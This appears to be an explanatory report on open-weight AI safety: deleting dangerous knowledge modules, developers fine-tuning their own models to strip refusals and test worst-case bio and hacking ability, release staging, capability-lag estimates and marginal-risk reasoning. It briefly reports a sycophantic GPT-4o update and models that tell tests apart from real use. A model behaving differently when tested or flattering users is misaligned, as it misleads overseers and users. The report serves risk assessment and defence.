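Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, have tried to reduce that cost by storing knowledge of each sensitive field in its own part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes their method, GRAM, which adds a small module of extra weights to each layer for every sensitive field. When the model is pretrained on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but training mostly or only adjusts the virology module. What the model learns about virology therefore collects in that module, which the developer can later delete.

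The developer could publish the weights without the module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories from its own server. One training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations, while filtering would require a separate run for each.

The main test used models with 800 million parameters and four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. Deleting a field's module removed knowledge of that field nearly as well as never training on it, and general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. GRAM also resisted hostile fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. But fine-tuning restored almost all the knowledge that an unlearning method, tested for comparison, was supposed to have removed.

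GRAM even beat filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. A filter misses unlabelled virology text, and the knowledge in it then spreads through the whole model. GRAM keeps all the modules active for unlabelled text, and the virology module absorbs much of the virology knowledge.

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Compared with a model trained on everything, the larger models lost more knowledge of the removed field and recovered less of it under attack. This is some evidence that the approach improves with scale, although in absolute terms the larger models still had more knowledge of the field than the smaller ones.

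These are early results. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text but have not yet turned one into a working assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

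Hacking may be one of those abilities, because fixing a security flaw and exploiting it both require understanding the same code. Moonshot tried to restrict Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability while keeping its general programming skills. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cybersecurity data from two later stages of training: mid-training, in which the model is trained on a selection of higher-quality text, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

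Moonshot then ran an internal test of how well models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro also beat its predecessor. Moonshot therefore released a model that was better at hacking than the previous one, though not as good as it could have been without the restrictions.

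Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which would matter to an attacker who gets only one try. But a model that succeeds about four times out of five is still very capable, and many attackers can try again or choose another target.

The gap may be so small because general programming skill is enough for most of the tasks. The model may also have learned a good deal about security in pretraining, before the stages that Moonshot cleaned. Or the test may be too easy to separate two strong models, in which case a harder one would show a larger difference.

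The scores also describe only the model as Moonshot trained it. Someone with the weights could fine-tune it on cybersecurity data, and the comparison doesn't show how quickly that would close the gap. The filtered-biology results are a poor guide, because those models had learned almost nothing about the missing subject, while K3.1 Pro has clearly learned a lot about cybersecurity.

Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest aim than making the model harmless. According to ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), the company accepts that K3.1 Pro can still identify security flaws but considers it weaker at this than other advanced models. By that standard, a result of 81% can count as a success as long as a closed model does better.

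### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can attack its own model before release to find out how much an attacker could get from the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods. After removing the model's refusals, they trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

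They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger precautions. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Checking only the published version of a model can mislead, as one biology test showed. On long-form questions about creating biological threats, the published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version surpassed the human expert baseline of about 20%. The modified version was still slightly behind o3 overall, beating it by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and losing on the other three internal tests. In four other tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it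 did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

The cybersecurity training achieved little. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking exercises, then tested it on professional-level ones it hadn't seen. Its score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Neither it nor o3 could break into any of five simulated computer networks without hints. The original model never refused these tasks, so refusals had not been holding it back. Most of its failures came from general faults such as managing time badly or giving up too early.

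OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, and the company published the weights.

The test has gaps that could have affected the result in either direction. OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so it probably overstated how far gpt-oss had moved beyond them. But it used limited training data and simple tools, and did not try restoring the filtered documents through further pretraining, so it may have understated what an attacker could achieve. A real attacker can wait for better tools and apply them to the same weights years later. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, although it published enough of the design for others to criticise.

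Each new model needs its own test because the cybersecurity result depended largely on gpt-oss being a mediocre agent. A model that manages its time well could respond very differently to the same training.

### Eleven days and twelve days

In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually and publishes the weights last. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own servers on July 16, 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. For K3.1 Pro, it waited 12 days.

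Until the weights are released, the developer still has the same control over the model as a closed provider, and outsiders can test it. The British and American governments' AI institutes assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights were due and found it well below that of the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Eleven days is long enough to catch some serious problems. OpenAI took about two days to recognise that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic, and the US government acted on a way around Fable 5's safeguards three days after launch. But people using a model through a server can't alter its weights, so they won't discover how it behaves after hostile fine-tuning. The developer has to test that separately, as OpenAI did, or offer fine-tuning on its own servers during the gap and monitor how customers use it.

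Moonshot AI also had practical reasons to wait before releasing K3's weights. In its launch announcement, the company said it was working with hosting companies and open-source programmers to prepare for the release, and it promised the weights by July 27. A public deadline makes it awkward to delay if a test turns up a problem.

Z.ai made publication of GLM-5.3 depend on the results of safety testing. Vetted security partners tested the model first, and Z.ai then gave wider access through an API. It published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues, whose framework the company helped write.

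Developers might one day have an option between keeping a model on a server and releasing it fully. Casper and colleagues describe a split model, in which users run most of the layers themselves and the developer keeps the rest on its server. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small, at least in the small models researchers have studied, and sending data between the user and the server for every token is slow. Encrypted models that run only on inputs the developer has approved are even further off, because current methods can handle tens of millions of parameters and K3 has 2.8 trillion.

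### What Concordia AI and Z.ai ask of developers

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 combines many of these measures into a voluntary procedure for open-weight models near the frontier. Tse and colleagues want developers to start before training by filtering the data and estimating the "safety gap", which is the difference in a model's dangerous ability with and without its safeguards. Research they cite found that the gap widens as models get larger.

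Before release, the developer should attack its own model as OpenAI did, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with what people can already get. It should judge the model by the strongest version a well-resourced attacker could make. An open-weight model therefore counts as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. If the developer later changes the data, the training methods or the tools the model can use, it should repeat the relevant tests.

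The results place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions without safeguards | Publish the weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or limit access to vetted users or an API |
| Red | The model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons | Suspend the release |

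The green zone is a demanding standard because it assumes that someone will strip the model's safeguards. The zone boundaries are less strict than the table suggests, because Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement about where a model will run, who might misuse it, what it would enable them to do and how well society could cope. Two developers could reasonably disagree about K3.1 Pro. One might put it in the green zone because closed models are better at hacking, and the other in the yellow zone because it succeeded in 81% of Moonshot's exploit tests.

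Because the framework is voluntary, the more permissive developer's judgement can prevail. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, had already warned that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Tse and colleagues also consider the case where a model is found to belong in the red zone only after its weights are public. By then the developer can't suspend anything, and hosting platforms and others who handle the copies have to respond.

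## How far open models trail the frontier

On general tests, the leading open-weight models of 2026 have matched closed models released two to six months earlier. In hacking, the delay has been about four to seven months. Estimates vary with the choice of test and with which of two methods researchers use to count the time, and news reports sometimes confuse the two.

### Months and points

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates it as a subtraction:

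lag = D − T

D is the open model's release date, and T is the first date on which a closed model scored at least as high on the same test. The score gap is the best closed model's score minus the best open-weight model's score on a given day.

Figures from June 17, 2026 show how far one open-weight model trailed the frontier in both time and score. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same set of tests on many models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, and Anthropic's Fable 5 already stood at 60, 9 points higher.

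The speed of the frontier connects the two numbers:

gap ≈ lag × points the frontier gains per month

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. If an open model is eight months behind a frontier that gains 6 points a year, the gap is 4 points. If the lag halves to four months but the frontier speeds up to 14 points a year, the gap grows to 4.7 points, leaving the open model's users further from the best available. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *On Kimi K3*, where he puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at least four and probably six months behind, which is fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

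### Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64 or 93 days behind

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated its lag behind closed models using the Progress Index, a second index from Artificial Analysis that places models released since late 2022 on one continuous scale. K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for which Artificial Analysis (2026) published results on September 1, 64 days before K3.1 Pro's release.

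Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days, which counts the lag to December 3, the day he wrote, instead of to K3.1 Pro's release 29 days earlier. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model that day. The headline of EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives 93 days as the time Moonshot took to catch up, which is a month too long. The figure actually measures how old the best freely downloadable capability was on December 3. That age rises by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

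Part of the 64 days came from Moonshot's staged release. K3.1 Pro was already on its API 52 days after Fable 5.1.

Raschka calculated the lag at release for several other models. Subtracting the lag from each model's release date gives the date a closed model first reached the same score, which identifies the closed model released that day.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Closed model at that level | Lag at release |
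|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 23, 2024 | GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 27, 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 23, 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 1, 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 1, 2026 | Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 175 days |

Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323, only 14 points below K3.1 Pro, but its lag behind the closed frontier on December 3 was 84 days longer. The closed frontier rises in steps, each time a company releases a better model, so a small difference in score can move an open model back by a whole step. The lag for a single model is therefore a rough figure, even when it is calculated to the day.

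The table shows no steady trend, since the second-shortest lag dates from 2024. Using the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb finds a clearer narrowing, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to a low of 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. But V3's lag was the longest on record, so almost any later lag would look like an improvement.

### General ability

Epoch AI averages the lag over long periods, which smooths out these steps. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. In October 2025, Epoch reported that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded down to three. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap on the index was 7 points, but it had sometimes closed completely. For example, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed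 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

Epoch AI recalculated the lag in May 2026. For each day from January 1 to May 28, the researchers found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, and the gap was 8 points. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and the researchers had changed their method.

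Both estimates count near-ties as catching up. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The six-month figure fits the 8-point gap better, because the frontier gains 14 points a year and so takes almost seven months to gain 8.

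Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used a different method and estimated that open models trail by 4.4 months. Mozilla promotes open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch's. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that rates models by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks they complete half the time. Mozilla also calculated that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends held, open models would catch up in a little under a year.

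Forecasts based on trends like these have a poor record. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, the open model K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag for GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's overall ability on par with that of GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

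All these estimates concern the largest open-weight models, which few people can run. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one GPU was 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year. A hobbyist with a consumer GPU may therefore be several times as far behind the frontier as a company that can rent eight B300 GPUs.

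### Hacking ability

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models trail the frontier in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, including attacks on websites and on encryption. A technically trained beginner could manage the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 call for ten or more years of experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

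The researchers also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack unaided. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where the attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking even when new.

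AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The new range is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models, and including V4-Pro's result on the simulated network would have widened it. AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of what it is doing in a long task.

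The open models were cheaper at their developers' listed prices. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repeated attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

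UK AISI and CAISI next tested Kimi K3 together, through Moonshot's hosted service, before the weights came out. They used "The Last Ones" and ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model receives a flaw and tries to build an attack that exploits it, earning partial credit for each stage, from crashing the program to making it run code the model chooses.

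K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it earned all its credit in the earlier stages and did not achieve full control in any of the 41 cases, whereas the most capable closed models did so in 20 on average. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

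K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done this, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own once someone gives it initial access. The simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is easier than a real network with a security team.

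The institutes did not convert these results into months. K3's overall hacking score has a wide margin of error and rests on ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run. Epoch AI's later figure covers more tests. On October 16, 2026, it placed GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models.

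ExploitBench scores are comparable only within the same set-up. In its own report on GLM-5.2, CAISI used a version of the test it had rebuilt, and the model scored 21.4% rather than the 24% in the joint report. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on the rebuilt test. K3's 32% came from a different set-up, so it can't be compared directly with that 57.2%. The number of full exploits, 0 against 20, is the safer guide to how far K3 was behind.

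### Why the estimates differ

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged the frontier by six months overall but only four months in hacking, where it matched Opus 4.6. Epoch's figures suggest the opposite pattern, with open models further behind in hacking than in general ability. The choice of tests can easily produce a difference of two months.

Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 show how much the measured lag depends on the choice of test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench.

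A test that most good models pass also hides differences between them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 is much stronger on most other tests. For this reason, SemiAnalysis used different benchmarks for different eras when it compared open and closed models. Someone who keeps using an old test will see open models catch up on it and may conclude that they have caught up in general.

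Long tasks tend to widen the gap. Suppose one model completes 99% of steps correctly and another 95%, and a single mistake ends the attempt. The first would finish a 32-step task about 72% of the time and the second about 19%. Real agents can often recover from mistakes, but this compounding of errors helps explain why GLM-5.2 looked four months behind on AISI's short tasks and almost seven months behind on the network.

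Developers can also train a model on a test's public questions, or on similar ones, which raises its score more than its general skill. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than closed models with similar public scores, plausibly because open-weight developers optimise more for the public tests. CAISI found such a case in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai put the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8.

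Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Eliciting a model's full ability takes work, such as finding the right instructions and tools, and evaluators seldom do this for every model. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower until CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. AISI made no special effort to elicit full ability and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models as a result. An attacker who worked on one model for months could get more out of it than evaluators do.

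The gap also depends on how long the models are allowed to reason. Artificial Analysis' *All Releases* lists Kimi K3 at 44 points with maximum effort and 30 with low effort, while Fable 5.1 drops only from 53 to 47. Comparisons at maximum effort therefore understate how far K3 trails at low effort. Fable 5.1 at low effort also beats K3 at maximum effort, at $2.37 a task against $2.00 for K3, so an open model may save little money when it needs more reasoning to compete.

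The evidence on closed models is incomplete as well. Companies do not release all their best models, and outsiders can test only the ones they can access. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent evaluators could not test Mythos 5. Fable 5's public score also understates its ability, because its safeguards passed roughly 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index to the weaker Opus 4.8. The British and American institutes avoided this problem in their test of K3 by using versions of the closed models with those outer safeguards switched off. Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score in private well before they released anything, so the lag between release dates can be shorter than the lag between developers.

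### Reconciling the Artificial Analysis scores

Depending on the report, the best open-weight model of late 2026 was 3, 12 or 18 points behind the frontier on the Intelligence Index. All three figures are correct. They differ because Artificial Analysis replaced the tests in the index twice in the second half of the year, and the scale changed each time.

| Time | Closed model | Open-weight model | Gap |
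|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| Autumn 2026, version 4.3 | Fable 5.1: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 | 9 |
| Late October 2026, version 5 | Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| Late November 2026, version 5 | Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

The July scores come from Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 scored 66 when it came out in September and 53 a few weeks later, although the model had not changed. Only the last two rows use the same version of the index, apart from a small revision, so only they show a real change in the gap. The gap grew by 6 points because Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which scored 65. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports the same score. On December 4, EconoTimes still reported the older gap of 11 to 12 points.

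The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index's move to version 5 widened the measured gap without any new model. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that the best open model was 3 points behind the top model under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5. Version 5 puts 60% of its weight on private questions or hidden answers, which makes it harder to train for the test. It also gives more weight to practical work by agents, so training aimed at public tests may not explain the whole increase in the gap.

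The average hides large differences between subjects. K3.1 Pro outscored every other model, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. On HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

In late October, before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the best models that people could download scored only 32 and trailed the frontier by 26 points. That gap shrank by more than half on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights. The second-best open model in Artificial Analysis' *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, a comparison page from November, is Tencent's Hy4 at 35, so open models' position near the frontier depended on one company's decision to publish.

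### The lag as time to prepare

AISI is interested in the lag because it gives defenders time to act. A new hacking ability usually appears first in a closed model, and defenders with access to that model can use it to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model offers the same ability without a provider's controls. Defenders have four to seven months of what AISI calls preparation time, according to its figures.

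They may have less time than it takes open models to match frontier scores, because attackers can use a model that is worse on average. K3 was far behind on the simulated network, but it completed the attack once in ten tries, and an attacker with many targets could accept that success rate.

Defenders also have to be able to use the closed model from the start. If the provider limits it to a few partners, everyone else has to start later or wait for those partners to share what they find. A classifier that blocks dangerous hacking requests may also block some defensive work. Finding a flaw protects no one until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it.

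That last step can help attackers, since a published fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases of the browser. Against this threat, a company has only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, no matter how many months the best closed model is ahead.

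The estimate of four to seven months is best read as the delay before capable strangers could have the tool. They could take longer to do damage with it, because networks with active defenders are harder to attack than AISI's simulation. The largest models are also hard to run, so an ability may reach well-funded groups months before it reaches amateurs.

### When open models will match Mythos Preview

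In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. Defenders most want to know when an open-weight model will match them. AISI warns against estimating this by adding the lag of four to seven months to April, because the lag does not predict whether future open models will repeat those jumps. That calculation would give a date between August and November 2026.

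GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had caught up with models from November 2025 to February 2026, before the jump. Their lag shows how long open developers took to match earlier, smaller advances. On CAISI's version of ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. An open developer might close that gap in one release or need several.

Averages of past lags may also leave out an advance until an open model has matched it. In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI could measure the delay only for scores that both open and closed models had reached. An advance that took open developers two years to repeat would not have affected such an average until the two years were over. Epoch's day-by-day method from 2026 handles this better because the lag keeps growing while open models are stuck.

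The conditions behind the past lag may also change. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as chips become harder to get and closed providers resist distillation. That is a journalist's estimate, and it came only weeks after K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days, the shortest in Raschka's list.

K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag is for general ability, and Moonshot had deliberately restricted the model's hacking skill, so it doesn't settle how far open models trail in hacking either. The last direct comparison was the joint test of K3, three months after the jump, when the best closed models built full exploits for 20 of 41 flaws and K3 built none. Repeating that test on each new open-weight model would give defenders a better estimate of how much time they have left than adding an average lag to a date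 in April.

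## How much danger a release adds

Someone who uses an open-weight model to commit a crime might have managed with another model or a search engine. Researchers therefore try to estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already pose. This added risk differs by field. Open image generators have clearly made the problem of sexual abuse imagery worse. State-backed hackers routinely use open language models, but they also use closed ones. In biology, the concern rests mostly on tests of what models know and on how long it would take to defend against a new virus.

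### Marginal risk

The definition is a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose a six-step procedure for assessing this difference. An analyst describes the threat and who might carry it out, the risk that exists without open models, and the defences already in place. The analyst then gathers evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining assumptions.

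Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. For instance, an open model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but much of that information is also on the internet. The incomplete studies could still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

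The formula doesn't specify what "without it" means. Suppose a new open-weight model writes convincing fraud emails. It saves the fraudster a lot of time compared with having no AI, and less compared with using a closed model that refuses half of such requests. It may save none compared with using last month's open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues accept several of these baselines, but warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because attackers get around closed models' safeguards too.

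They also acknowledge that the procedure can't settle whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of.

### When the baseline rises

A developer that compares its model with the latest open-weight models uses a standard that loosens over time. Suppose each release adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, and each developer considers 5% acceptable. After ten releases, the risk is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times its starting level. After fifteen, it has more than doubled. If the developers had instead agreed on a limit of 20% above the starting level, the fourth release would have exceeded it.

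AI companies often don't make clear what they compare a model's risk with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews their safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether the baseline is a world without modern AI or one that includes the riskiest models already available. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if each release looks acceptable. For this reason, Tse and colleagues ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

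Some companies have reserved the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. They reason that the danger already exists, so matching the competitor adds nothing to it. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* gives several reasons to doubt this. A company can easily misjudge a rival's model. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second model with weak safeguards adds to them even if the first model's were just as weak. And one company's decision could lead many others to lower their standards at once.

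Open-weight developers also match one another's releases quickly. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a release that its developer had judged safe against such a "moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

A fixed baseline also has a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that it could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards. Refusing a new release also doesn't undo earlier ones. The latest models are therefore the right comparison for judging what one more release would change. But somebody also has to track the total danger, because nobody can reduce it later by withdrawing open-weight models. Society would have to strengthen its defences instead.

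### A one-way decision

Marginal risk is uncertain before release, and the developer can't reverse the decision if the estimate turns out to be wrong. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 10, releasing a dangerous one openly costs 200, and a test that always finds the danger costs 1. Keeping a model private brings nothing and costs nothing. If *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, the average results are:

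release without testing = 10(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 10 − 210*p*

test first, then release only if safe = 10(1 − *p*) − 1 = 9 − 10*p*

Testing first is better when 200*p* is greater than 1, which means the chance of danger exceeds 0.5%. Skipping the test makes sense only if the developer is more than 99.5% sure that its model is safe.

The provider of a closed model can limit the damage by withdrawing it. If withdrawal reduced the loss caused by a dangerous release from 200 to 20, testing would be worthwhile only if the probability of danger were above 5%. In this example, testing a model that cannot be withdrawn is worthwhile at a tenth of that probability.

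Real tests sometimes miss dangerous models, so the table adds a test that finds only half of them. It assumes that the developer releases every model that passes.

| Chance of danger | Release without testing | Perfect test | Test that misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.95 | 8.95 | 8.45 |
| 1% | 7.9 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| 2% | 5.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| 5% | −0.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | −11 | 8 | −2 |

The weaker test is worth running only above 1%, because it prevents half as much harm for the same price. If it also rejects one in ten safe models, the threshold rises to about 2%, because the developer loses the benefit of those models.

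The bottom row matters more for a risky model. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, passing the weaker test lowers that chance only to 5.3%. Releasing it would still lose about 1 on average, so the developer should keep it private. Better tests would help, but they are getting harder to design. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

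The calculation also depends on which models are already public. If one of them is equally dangerous, releasing a second might add a harm of only 10 instead of 200. Testing would then be worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeded 10%. A developer can therefore justify skipping the test by comparing its model with those that careless rivals have already released.

Economists studied this kind of choice long before AI companies faced it. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) analysed decisions to develop natural land. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains their result with a forest that someone could clear for farming. The value of the crops is fairly predictable, but nobody knows what the forest's species might be worth. Preserving the forest now leaves both choices open, which clearing it does not. The quasi-option value is the average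 gain from waiting for more information before deciding. At a 2% chance of danger, a perfect test has a quasi-option value of 3 (8.8 minus 5.8) after its cost.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which a decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. They did not conclude that people should avoid irreversible actions. An open release can still be justified if its benefits are large and the chance of danger is small.

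Waiting also helps only if the developer can learn something in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that arrives without the irreversible step from information that only the step can produce. An oil company, for example, may have to drill to find out whether there is oil. If people could discover a model's dangers only by releasing it, the case for delay would be much weaker.

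Developers can learn a good deal without publishing a model, by attacking it themselves or giving outside auditors full access to the weights. But a few auditors will miss things that thousands of strangers would find. Developers can't publish weights on a trial basis, so the closest substitute is private access for a larger group of outsiders.

The OECD adds that delay can do harm, as when the climate keeps warming while governments wait for better science. Supporters of open weights see a similar harm in withholding capable models from people who could use them for defence.

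### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

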